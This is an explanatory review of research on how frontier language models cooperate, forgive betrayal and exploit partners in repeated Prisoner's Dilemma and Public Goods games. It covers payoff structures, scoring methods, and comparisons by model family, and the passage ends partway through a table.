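# How frontier language models differ in cooperation, forgiveness and exploitation in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods games

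## What are the two games, and how is a model's play scored?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each player gains by defecting, yet all are worse off if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. Economists and biologists have long studied these dilemmas with two games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the Public Goods game, each member of a group decides how much to put into a shared pool that pays out to everyone. Both games usually run over many rounds, which lets players build trust, retaliate or take advantage of one another.

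Since about 2023, researchers have had large language models (the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) play these games. The models differ by developer, size and version. Some cooperate most of the time and some almost never. In groups, some free-ride, contributing little or nothing while taking their share of the pool. People have begun to let such models negotiate and buy things for them, so the differences could matter outside the laboratory. But whether one model is "more cooperative" than another depends on the game, the partner and how the experimenter counted the moves, all of which vary between studies.

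### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of the studies use the payoffs from the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player choosing the row.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Defecting therefore dominates, meaning that it is better whatever the partner does. Both players can work this out, so both defect and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone.

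In repeated play, two rounds of mutual cooperation (3 + 3) should also earn a player more than one round of exploiting and one of being exploited (5 + 0). Otherwise a pair does best by taking turns exploiting each other. Researchers who alter the payoffs can break this condition by accident. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) had 25 models play four versions of the game. In the "harsh" version a lone defector gets 7, so turn-taking averages 3.5 a round and beats steady cooperation. Two models that took turns would earn the most as a pair but score as 50 per cent cooperative. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) made cooperation harder without breaking the condition. It gave 10 for mutual cooperation, 0 to a lone cooperator, 10 + x to a lone defector and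 x for mutual defection. For any x between 0 and 10, the game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma and steady cooperation beats turn-taking.

Repetition changes the argument for defecting because a partner can answer tomorrow what a player does today. How much this counts depends on the shadow of the future, the weight of later rounds in a present choice, which the chance of the game continuing determines. Let w be the probability that the game stops after any given round, so that it lasts 1/w rounds on average. Now take a partner who cooperates until the first defection and never again afterwards. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/w. Defecting at once brings 5, and then 1 for each of the (1 − w)/w rounds still expected. Cooperation is at least as good when

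3/w ≥ 5 + (1 − w)/w, that is, when w ≤ 1/2.

Against a milder partner, who only copies the other player's last move, a selfish player is tempted to defect once and cooperate again in the next round. That earns 5 + 0, compared with 3 + 3(1 − w) for cooperating in both rounds, so cooperation holds only when w ≤ 1/3. The game must therefore be expected to last longer for a selfish player to keep cooperating with a milder partner than with a stricter one.

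Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ended their games with a probability of 10, 25 or 75 per cent after each round. By these thresholds, a selfish but far-sighted player could cooperate with either partner at 10 or 25 per cent, but with neither at 75. Pal and colleagues used probabilities from 1 to 50 per cent, and 50 per cent is exactly the threshold for the unforgiving partner.

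If both players know that the game has ten rounds, nobody can punish a defection in round ten, so both should defect there. But then nothing in round ten depends on what happens in round nine, so both should defect in round nine as well, and so on back to the start. This reasoning is called backward induction. Defection in the known last round or rounds is called endgame defection. In the very last round, it requires no assumptions about the partner, because defecting scores higher whatever the partner does. Defecting in earlier rounds requires each player to expect the other to reason the same way, and a player whose partner has cooperated eight times running has some reason to doubt that. People have never followed the argument very well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* recounts informal experiments from around 1950, by Howard Raiffa among others, in which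 neither "tutored" nor "untutored" subjects played as it predicts.

So how the experimenter describes the game's length matters. Affonso announced ten rounds. Pal and colleagues ran the same ten-round games twice, telling the models once that the interaction lasts 10 rounds and once that it lasts "at least 10 rounds". The second wording removes the known end and changes nothing else.

### The Public Goods game

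In a group, each player starts the round with an endowment e and contributes some part of it. The experimenter multiplies the sum of all contributions by a factor r, which is larger than 1 but smaller than the number of players n, and divides the result equally. With cᵢ for the contribution of player i, that player ends the round with

e − cᵢ + (r/n) × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ).

Pfattheicher and Keller (2014), in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, gave human volunteers a common version with four players, an endowment of 20 and r = 1.6. If all four contribute everything, the pool of 80 grows to 128 and each player gets 32. If one player keeps the 20 while the others contribute everything, the pool of 60 grows to 96 and each player gets 24 from it, so the contributors end with 24 and the free-rider ends with 44. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 20.

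This depends on the ratio r/n, here 0.4, which economists call the marginal per capita return. A token in the pool is worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the player who contributed it. As *Discriminatory punishment undermines the enforcement of group cooperation* sets out for the same numbers, a player who contributes 20 gets 8 back, a loss of 12 whatever the others do. Contributing nothing therefore dominates, just as defecting does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With two players the games coincide, a point that *Action Being Character* makes in general form. With an endowment of 20 and r still at 1.6, a lone free-rider gets 36, two contributors get 32 each, two free-riders get 20 each, and a lone contributor gets 16, the same ordering as the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

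Cooperation is harder to sustain in bigger groups. In a group of seven with the same factor, each contributed token returns only 0.23 to the player who contributed it. A player who stops contributing in order to punish one free-rider also takes money from all the others, so experimenters often add a way of punishing individuals. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play 15 rounds, and each agent chose every round between a group with sanctions and a group without. Members of the sanctioning group received 20 extra tokens. They could spend one of these to take 3 tokens from another member or give 1. The paper's figures of 52 tokens for full cooperation and 40 for universal free-riding include the extra 20; without it they are the usual 32 and 20.

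Contributions vary in size, so researchers have to decide how much counts as cooperating. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report the average contribution, and also classify an agent as a high contributor if it gives 15 tokens or more and a free-rider if it gives 5 or fewer. Under that rule, an agent that gives 6 tokens every round is never classed as a free-rider, even though it relies largely on the others' contributions.

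### Cooperation rates and memory-one profiles

The simplest score is the cooperation rate, the share of a model's moves that are cooperative, pooled over a stated set of games and opponents. It is simple to compute but easily misread, because it depends on the partners' habits as well as the model's own.

A memory-one profile measures forgiveness and exploitation separately. It consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the previous round (p_CC, p_CD, p_DC and p_DD, with the model's own move first). p_CD is the chance that a model cooperates right after it cooperated and its partner defected, which is forgiveness in the strict sense. A low p_DC indicates exploitation, because a model that has just defected against a cooperating partner will probably defect again. A full description also needs the probability of cooperating in the first round.

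Theorists had described the standard strategies in this form long before language models played these games. The table lists seven of them in the order (p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD). Every strategy except always defect starts by cooperating. The last three columns show each strategy's calculated cooperation rate over ten rounds against three simple partners. The rates for generous tit-for-tat are based on q = 0.1, the value Payne and Alloui-Cros used.

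| Strategy | Profile | Partner always cooperates | Partner defects in round one only | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always defect | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tit-for-tat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| Grim trigger | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 100% | 10% | 50% |
| Forgiver | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 100% | 90% | 50% |
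| Generous tit-for-tat | (1, q, 1, q) | 100% | 91% | 19% |

Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its move after earning 3 or 5 and changes it after earning 0 or 1, so it keeps exploiting a partner who does not retaliate. Generous tit-for-tat follows tit-for-tat but cooperates after a defection with a small probability q.

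Despite its name, Forgiver always defects right after a betrayal, so its p_CD is zero. It cooperates again after mutual defection and after its own defection against a cooperator. A partner who always defects against Forgiver therefore earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, an average of exactly 3, which is the same as for mutual cooperation. In an endless game the exploiter gains nothing. If the game may stop, the exploiter can expect to earn more than it would from mutual cooperation, because the 5 comes first. This is why Pal and colleagues find that Forgiver is a Nash equilibrium against itself when w = 0 but not for any w above zero.

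The table also shows that a high cooperation rate can reveal little about a player's strategy. Six of the seven strategies look identical against a partner who always cooperates. Distinguishing tit-for-tat from grim trigger requires a partner who defects once, and distinguishing it from Forgiver requires one who keeps defecting.

The word "forgiveness" can mislead in a similar way. Affonso measures it as the chance of cooperating after any defection by the partner, which pools p_CD with p_DD. The result therefore depends on the partner as well as the strategy. Over ten rounds against constant defection, Forgiver cooperates after 4 of the 9 defections it can respond to, a forgiveness rate of 44 per cent. Against a partner who defects once and then cooperates, the same strategy scores zero. Although the pooled rate is not p_CD, it is still informative if all models faced the same partners.

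Some sensible strategies cannot be described by four numbers. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row. Gradual, a program in the tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros, answers each new defection with as many defections as the partner has committed so far, so it has no single p_CD.

### Getting a model to play

In these experiments, a language model gets all its information about the game from its prompt, the text the experimenter sends. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that later studies follow. Its prompt contains the rules in plain sentences, a list of both players' moves so far, and a question, which the model answers with one letter. The experimenter adds both players' answers to the list and sends the longer prompt for the next round, for ten rounds in all.

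Akata and colleagues named the options F and J because words like "cooperate" and "defect" carry a judgement and because a model has probably read a lot about the Prisoner's Dilemma in training. Affonso draws one of six letter pairs at random for each trial and shuffles the order of the options. Pal and colleagues always use L for cooperation, so a bias toward L would make a model look more cooperative than it is, though a constant bias could not explain answers that change with the previous round. Other studies do not disguise the game. The prompt in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) names it, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ask for C or D and state that the goal is to maximize the total score. Neutral wording may not hide much anyway. When Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, presented the game as, for instance, a negotiation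 over trade protocols, the models still produced recognizably game-theoretic plans.

Each model needs to be asked more than once because the same prompt can produce different answers. How much they vary depends partly on a setting called temperature. Affonso used a temperature of 1, which allows plenty of variation, and ran five trials per pairing for 16 mostly cheaper models but only one for nine frontier models. (Affonso's counts should be treated with care, because the first group alone has 54,560 trials, more than the 51,906 given for the whole dataset.) Pal and colleagues asked each question 50 times, with settings that make most models nearly deterministic. Fifty identical answers under those settings are closer to a single observation than to 50 independent ones. They show what the model does by default, but little about how consistently it would do the same at the settings of an ordinary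 product.

When the partners are fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, every model faces the same strategies, so differences in the results come from the models. Fixed programs are also the easiest way to create important situations, such as giving a model a partner that always cooperates and seeing whether the model exploits it. But they can't be used to test how a model does with a partner that adapts its strategy to the situation. The mix of programs also affects the average, because including more programs that never cooperate makes every reciprocating model appear less cooperative.

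In self-play a model plays against copies of itself, and in cross-play it plays against other models. Self-play is the natural test for someone who plans to run many copies of one system. But if the copies cooperate from the first round on, they never reach the other three outcomes, and the experimenter learns only p_CC. Cross-play is closer to an open market of agents, but each result depends on both models, so it takes many pairings to work out which one caused a breakdown. In Affonso's data, only the 16 cheaper models played one another, while the frontier models played only against programs. The overall cooperation rates of frontier and cheaper models therefore reflect different partners, which weakens comparisons between the two groups.

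Pal and colleagues test a model without having it play an opponent. They ask for its opening move, and for its next move after each of the four possible outcomes of the round that supposedly came before. Experimenters who work with people call this the strategy method; *Utilizing Incentivized Economic Experiments to Test for Social Skills Acquisition* describes a version in which players state their reply to each possible move of the other side. The method shows how the model responds to every outcome, including those that never occur in games where both sides keep cooperating. Researchers can use the answers to calculate how the model would do against an opponent it has never played, and to check whether its strategy is what Pal and colleagues call a partner (a Nash equilibrium that fully cooperates with its own copy) or a rival (a strategy that never earns less than its opponent).

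The weakness of this method is that the history is invented. A model that would never defect first must answer as if it just had, and it sees only one round, whereas a deployed system would see all of them. When Pal and colleagues supplied two rounds instead of one, some answers depended on the older round. They also had the models play real ten-round games, and the results agreed with the profiles. But no model defected before the last round, so the games confirmed only the opening move and p_CC and didn't test the three numbers that describe play after a defection.

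One could instead estimate the four probabilities from ordinary games, as Payne and Alloui-Cros did. Pal and colleagues object that these estimates measure something different. A model in those games sees up to 20 past moves, so its observed p_CD averages its responses to a first defection by a partner who has long cooperated and a fifth defection by one who has defected repeatedly. The objection seems right, but the averages describe what models did with a history in front of them, which may be more useful for predicting behaviour in a real deployment. The two kinds of probability should be reported in separate columns.

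The last approach is to ask a model for a complete strategy. Willis and colleagues had two models write strategies in ordinary language, 25 for each of three requested attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral) under each style of prompt, and had ChatGPT-4o turn them into Python programs. A program can play a thousand rounds with very little computation, and people can read it before using it. In some matches, the researchers replaced 10 per cent of moves with the opposite move to simulate mistakes. Asking for a complete strategy also avoids a problem they cite from earlier work, that models choosing move by move may not notice when a partner mirrors them.

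But a written plan is evidence of how a model plans, and it doesn't show whether the model would follow the plan when choosing round by round. In this case, a second model also turned the plan into code, the researchers fixed bugs by hand, and the prompt set the attitude. Strategies written for the same request also varied a lot in quality, so a single sample is weak evidence.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the model writes the program itself, and each program can read its opponent's source code. This makes the game somewhat different from ordinary play, where a partner can only guess whether the model will carry out a threat to retaliate. Open code lets a player make a credible commitment, which is a promise or threat that others believe because they can expect the player to carry it out. The prompt also asks for "a winning strategy" from "an expert game theorist", so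 an uncompromising program may reflect the request as much as the model.

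## How often do different model families cooperate?

The earliest studies of language models in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma seemed to reach opposite conclusions. Akata and colleagues described GPT-4, then OpenAI's largest model, as unforgiving and selfish. A year later, *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) reported that two other models cooperated more than people do. Some of the disagreement came from differences between the models, but much of it came from differences in partners and prompts, which also complicate the larger comparisons that followed.

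### GPT-4, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5

In the 2025 version of their study, Akata and colleagues paired five models with one another, with copies of themselves and with three simple programs. The models were GPT-4, two older OpenAI models (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2. Each player scored 8 when both cooperated and 5 when both defected, while a lone defector scored 10 and a lone cooperator 0. One program defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the rest. GPT-4 cooperated with it in the first round and defected in the other nine.

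Being unforgiving earned GPT-4 90 points, when tit-for-tat would have earned 74 and constant cooperation 72. Akata and colleagues changed the order and names of the options, the units of payment, the cover story and the length of the game, and GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly every version. When they told it beforehand that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. But when they told it that the other player can sometimes make mistakes, it went back to cooperating in round three.

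In the same data, GPT-4 never defected against the four partners that never defected themselves, including a copy of itself, but it cooperated in only 10 to 30 per cent of rounds with the other four. Claude 2 defected in 80 or 90 per cent of rounds with every partner. Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 never defected, even against a program that always did.

Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play ten rounds against GPT-4. In one condition GPT-4 played as usual, and in the other it had to predict the person's move before choosing its own. The prediction step slightly raised the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated but did not change people's scores.

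Fontana and colleagues tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 in games of 100 rounds, and repeated each game 100 times. The partner was a program that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, which the researchers varied from 0 to 1. Llama 2 hardly cooperated when its partner cooperated up to 40 per cent of the time. Above that, its cooperation rose steeply, and from about 70 per cent its play looked most like the strategy of always cooperating. GPT-3.5 responded less to its partner's cooperation rate. It cooperated in 20 to 40 per cent of rounds with partners that mostly defected, and never quite reached full cooperation, even with a partner that always cooperated. Llama 3 cooperated in less than 30 per cent of rounds unless its partner always cooperated, in which case it cooperated almost fully.

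A random partner is an odd test of cooperativeness, because its moves don't depend on what the model does. Defecting therefore earns more in every round, and a model that cooperates is either giving points away or failing to detect that the partner is random. The comparison with people is also loose. Fontana and colleagues ran no human subjects and instead compared their models with earlier experiments in which people played other people, who could reward cooperation.

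The two studies also disagree about Llama 2. In the first, it never defected in ten rounds against an opponent that always defected. In the second, it moved to steady defection within five to ten rounds. The second study's prompt told the model to score as many points as possible in the long run. It also listed running totals, which Fontana and colleagues added after Llama 2 failed questions about the state of the game. When the prompt included only the last ten rounds, Llama 2 kept defecting against the constant defector, but with the full history it gradually returned to cooperation and cooperated fully after round 50. The researchers chose the ten-round window because it produced the sensible result. This is a reasonable way to make a model follow the game, but it means Llama 2's cooperation rate partly reflects the experimenters' choice.

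### Twenty-five models in one comparison

In April 2026, Affonso released results for 25 models from seven developers, enough to compare whole families. The models played 38 different games, which Affonso sorts into eight groups: cooperation, coordination, competition, trust, fairness, negotiation, strategic depth and risk. The cooperation rates in the table, given in per cent, come only from the first group, in which the models played 7,668 games in total. The table separates the two experimental designs. Nine frontier models played only against fixed programs, while sixteen mostly cheaper models also played against one another.

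| Developer | Frontier models, programs only | Mostly cheaper models, programs and one another |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6: 71.5; Sonnet 4.6: 70.9; Opus 4.5: 70.4; Sonnet 4.5: 69.0 | Claude Haiku 4.5: 39.8; Haiku 4.5 Thinking: 39.3 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 56.2; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 35.7 | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8; 2.5 Flash: 28.5; 2.5 Flash Thinking: 26.5; 2.0 Flash: 8.3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 53.7; GPT-5.4: 48.4; GPT-5.3: 23.0 | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3; GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5; GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1; GPT-5 Mini: 6.3; GPT-5 Nano: 1.5 |
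| Others | | Qwen 3.5 Flash (Alibaba): 49.4; Ministral 14B (Mistral): 37.5; DeepSeek R1: 36.6; DeepSeek V3: 31.0; Llama 3.3 70B (Meta): 19.9 |

Affonso's headline result is that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates 48 times as often as GPT-5 Nano. This ratio depends heavily on GPT-5 Nano's rate, which is close to zero. Without that model, the highest rate would be 11 times the lowest.

These numbers pool ten games, although the paper's opening figure labels them as Prisoner's Dilemma rates. Four of the games are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three are Public Goods games. The others are a commons game, in which players harvest from a shared resource that collapses if they take too much, a game about splitting a restaurant bill, and the El Farol bar game, in which players choose whether to visit a bar that is worth visiting only if fewer than 60 per cent of them turn up. Staying away from a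 crowded bar is in a player's own interest, so it is hard to say which move should count as cooperation. The pooled rate is therefore a rough guide to how a model plays the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The models were much more alike in the other groups of games. Affonso measures the spread between models with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was 0.06 for coordination, where players try to match each other's choices, and 0.11 for strategic depth, which covers games about outguessing other players. The cooperation rates in the table have a coefficient of about 0.5. An index of competitiveness in auctions and similar games ranged only from 0.28 to 0.38. Measures of trust, like cooperation rates, varied widely, from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5.

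Affonso attributes models' strategic competence to the similar texts they all learn from, and their cooperativeness to later training, which each developer does differently. This is plausible, but the experiment can't test it because it didn't vary the training. Part of the convergence may also come from the scoring. A coordination rate is the share of rounds in which two players' choices match, so each model's score depends equally on its own choices and its partners'. The group of games also includes matching pennies, in which one player wants to match and the other wants to avoid it, and two players who randomize well will match in about half of the rounds.

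### Changes from one generation to the next

Cooperation rates moved in opposite directions at OpenAI and Google. Affonso reports that the rate for OpenAI's Mini models fell over three generations, from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 and then 6.3 per cent. The rate for its smaller Nano models fell over two, from 15.1 per cent to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. The rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 to 28.5 to 56.8 per cent. These are the most trustworthy trends in the study because all of these models belong to the design with cross-play and faced broadly the same pool of partners.

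Affonso warns, based on the OpenAI figures, that a company replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times more often. That multiple is wrong, because defection slightly less than doubled, from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent, while cooperation fell by a factor of eight, from 50.3 to 6.3 per cent. The number 33 comes from dividing GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate by GPT-5 Nano's. The broader warning still holds, because a company that relied on a cooperative agent would certainly notice cooperation falling from 50 to 6 per cent.

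The larger models don't follow the trends seen in the small models, where OpenAI's cooperation rate fell and Google's rose. GPT-4.1 cooperated at 53.7 per cent, GPT-5.3 at 23.0 and GPT-5.4 at 48.4, so OpenAI's rate fell by more than half and then mostly recovered. Google's rate fell from 56.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These two Google rates come from only 61 and 56 games, but their 95 per cent confidence intervals (47 to 65, and 26 to 46) don't overlap.

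Extended reasoning made little difference to cooperation. The study tested two models with and without it, and turning it on lowered cooperation by 0.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated about 6 points more than its ordinary model V3. These gaps are small compared with the differences between model generations.

Another comparison across generations found the opposite trend for OpenAI. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) compares an older and a newer model from each of the three developers, using the same scripted partners. OpenAI's cooperation rate rose from 42.9 per cent for GPT-4o to 54.4 per cent for GPT-5.2, while Anthropic's barely changed, from 56.8 per cent for Claude 3.5 to 56.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the main runs, the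 researchers asked only the newer models to explain every decision, which may have affected the comparison. Still, the rise for OpenAI's full-sized models makes it less likely that the company's training has moved all its models in one direction.

De Melo and colleagues also included a check that most studies lack. The models played a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns more than defecting whatever the partner does. The older models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, while the newer models cooperated every time. GPT-4o, one of the older models, justified defecting after a round of mutual defection as the safer choice, although defecting earned less. A defection by an older model may therefore reflect confusion rather than self-interest, and a change in cooperation between generations may partly reflect a change in how well the models understand the game.

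*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeats the method of Willis and colleagues, in which models write complete strategies. It ranks four recent models by how often their cooperative strategies take over a simulated population, and GPT-5.4 Mini comes first. This is only weak evidence against an OpenAI decline, because GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies succeeded partly because its aggressive ones were bad. Under the basic prompt, the aggressive strategies earned less than half as much as the cooperative ones. When the prompt asked for neutral strategies, those by GPT-5.4 Mini cooperated with one another in 88 per cent of moves, compared with almost 100 per cent for those by the two Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4.6. By this more direct measure, GPT-5.4 Mini was the least cooperative of the four, although 88 per cent is still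 far above anything in Affonso's table. Models seem to cooperate more when they plan a strategy for a long game than when they choose move by move against a mix of opponents.

### How much of the difference comes from the partners?

The four frontier models from Anthropic are the most cooperative in Affonso's table. Anthropic's two Haiku versions are 30 points lower, and Affonso suggests that cooperation among Anthropic's models grows with capability. However, the two groups were tested under different designs, so their opponents may explain some of the gap. The frontier models played programs, many of which start by cooperating and reward cooperation, whereas the Haiku versions also played models such as GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which defect almost regardless of what their partner does.

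The size of this effect can be estimated from Affonso's counts. In rounds where the model had a previous move to answer, Claude Opus 4.6's partner had just cooperated 72 per cent of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5's partner 50 per cent. Suppose each model kept its own chance of cooperating after its partner cooperated and after its partner defected, but both had Haiku's partners. Opus would then cooperate in about 49 per cent of these rounds and Haiku in 37. If both had Opus's partners, the figures would be about 68 and 51. Giving both models the same partners therefore shrinks the gap from about 31 points to between 12 and 17.

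This calculation probably removes too much of the gap. A program like tit-for-tat cooperates more with a player who cooperates more, so Opus itself caused part of the difference in the partners' behaviour. It seems safe to conclude that Opus 4.6 is more cooperative than Haiku 4.5, but by less than the raw gap.

The same confusion affects Affonso's claim that the developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than size, reasoning ability or generation. The supporting table lists only averages and ranges for each developer, which can't establish this. In a rough check using the 25 published rates, grouping the models by developer accounts for about 40 per cent of the variance between them, and grouping them by design accounts for about 36 per cent. Random grouping would account for 25 per cent on average with seven groups, the number of developers, but only 4 per cent with two, the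 number of designs. Allowing for chance, design therefore predicts cooperation at least as well as developer does, but these data don't show how much of the difference between designs is due to the models' size and how much to their partners.

The developer probably matters. The three large developers rank in the same order within each design. Average cooperation among the frontier models is 70 per cent for Anthropic, 46 for Google and 42 for OpenAI, and among the cheaper ones it is 40, 30 and 22. But the families of cheaper models overlap so much that their averages are of little use. Gemini 3 Flash was the most cooperative of all sixteen, followed by GPT-4o Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, and all three were well ahead of Anthropic's Haiku.

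Among the frontier models, Anthropic's lead is clearer but is based on few games. Claude Opus 4.6 was about 15 points more cooperative than Gemini 3 Pro, with a margin of error of roughly 12 points. The models completed different numbers of games, from 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 90 for GPT-5.3. Because each pairing of game and program had only one trial, the models can't all have faced the same set of pairings.

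De Melo and colleagues controlled the partners much more strictly. Every model played 20-round games against two scripted programs. The generous program always rewarded cooperation and often overlooked a defection. The extortionate program cooperated just often enough to encourage the model to cooperate, but never scored lower than the model. The researchers also varied what they told the model about the partner's reputation and which facial expressions they showed it, and ran ten games for each of the 18 combinations.

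Under these conditions, the families cooperated at almost the same rate: Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 56.7 per cent of rounds, GPT-5.2 in 54.4 and Gemini 3 in 52.3. The partner's strategy mattered far more. On average, the three models cooperated in 91.2 per cent of rounds with the generous program and 17.7 per cent with the extortionate one.

This result does not necessarily contradict Affonso, because the two studies used different opponents. A generous partner pushes almost any reciprocating model towards full cooperation, and an extortionate one pushes it towards defection. A reciprocating model that plays half its games against each will therefore end up in the middle, which leaves little room for differences between models to show. Affonso's programs included random players, players that begin by defecting and players that do the opposite of the model's last move, and models may well differ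 more in how they respond to those. The model versions also differed, since Affonso did not test GPT-5.2. But both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cooperated in 71 per cent of its moves in one and 57 per cent in the other. A buyer who compared one model's rate from the first study with another's from the second could easily rank the two the wrong way round.

### Are the models more cooperative than people?

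Affonso places people near the middle of the range of models, based on reviews of human experiments that found average cooperation of about 37 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma and average contributions of about 38 per cent in Public Goods games. But the Prisoner's Dilemma figure is for games played once, while Affonso's models met the same partner for ten rounds, so the right comparison would be people who also expect to meet again.

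*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) used a closer match, an experiment published by Montero-Porras and colleagues in 2022. Participants played 100 rounds, 92 of them with a fixed partner and 96 with a partner who kept changing. They cooperated in 56.1 per cent of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with changing partners. This is consistent with the shadow of the future, the idea that people cooperate more when they expect to meet the same partner again.

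Gao and Raffo tested five small open-weight models with the same payoffs. Most cooperated far more than people did, and at similar rates whether or not their partner changed.

| Player | Fixed partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini | 28.0% | 50.0% |

Falcon 7B, like Gemma, cooperated more than 87 per cent of the time with both fixed and changing partners. Llama 3.1 8B was less extreme but, like Phi Mini, cooperated more when its partners changed, whereas people cooperated more with a fixed partner. Phi Mini's cooperation rate with a fixed partner matched the human rate with changing partners, but a similar average doesn't necessarily mean similar behaviour.

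The evidence is thin because each model appears to have played only one series of 100 rounds per condition, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. The prompt told the models to act as a human decision-maker with limited ability to work out the best strategy, so the results show how the models imitate people, which may differ from how they play by default. In the version with changing partners, the model's partner had no memory, unlike the human players. The models are also small and of an older kind, so their behavior is weak evidence of how Claude or GPT-5.4 would play.

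The human cooperation rate of 56 per cent with a fixed partner is still a useful benchmark for the other studies. It is well above the 37 per cent that Affonso uses as a baseline, and close to the rates of Gemini 3 Pro and of all three newer models in the experiment by de Melo and colleagues. By that standard, OpenAI's smallest recent models are much less cooperative than people. It is harder to say whether Anthropic's frontier models are more cooperative than people, because the models played against programs, while the people played against other people, who reward cooperation less reliably than tit-for-tat does.

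### The newest models

A limited search in October 2026 found no cooperation rates for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. The most recent models with published rates are Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are one or more releases behind. Extending the trends to their successors would be guesswork. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro, although the trend up to then would have led readers to expect at least as much cooperation.

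## How do models respond to a betrayal?

A model's overall cooperation rate is a poor guide to how it will respond to betrayal. In a tournament by Payne and Alloui-Cros, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini both cooperated in 96 per cent of their moves. But in the round after a partner exploited them, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 63 per cent of the time and GPT-4o mini 47 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 92.5 per cent of its moves overall, but 9 per cent of the time after being exploited.

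Payne and Alloui-Cros concluded that Claude was the most forgiving of the three, but later studies of newer Claude models seem to contradict this. In January 2026, Pal and colleagues reported that Claude Sonnet 4 never cooperated right after a partner exploited it. In Affonso's data from April, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after only 4.5 per cent of its partners' defections, compared with 18.3 per cent for GPT-4o mini. The studies disagree partly because they counted different things as a response to a betrayal, and partly because the models they tested behave differently.

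### Betrayals in full matches

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments in which every player met every other in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs. Each match had a fixed probability of ending after each round and could last at most 30 rounds. Each tournament had five phases, and between phases successful players gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. In six of the tournaments, one OpenAI model and one Google model competed with ten programs, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and one that chose at random.

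The seventh was mainly a contest between language models, and each match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after every round. It began with four copies each of Claude 3 Haiku (a small model from March 2024), GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the random player and a "Bayesian" program that estimates which of four simple strategies its partner is following and plays the best reply.

Before each move, the researchers gave the model a prompt with the payoffs, the chance that the match would end and both players' recent moves. They instructed it to maximize its score and to explain its reasoning before choosing. They then counted how often each model cooperated after each outcome. The results for the three-company tournament follow.

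| Player | After mutual cooperation (p_CC) | After the partner exploited it (p_CD) | After it exploited the partner (p_DC) | After mutual defection (p_DD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
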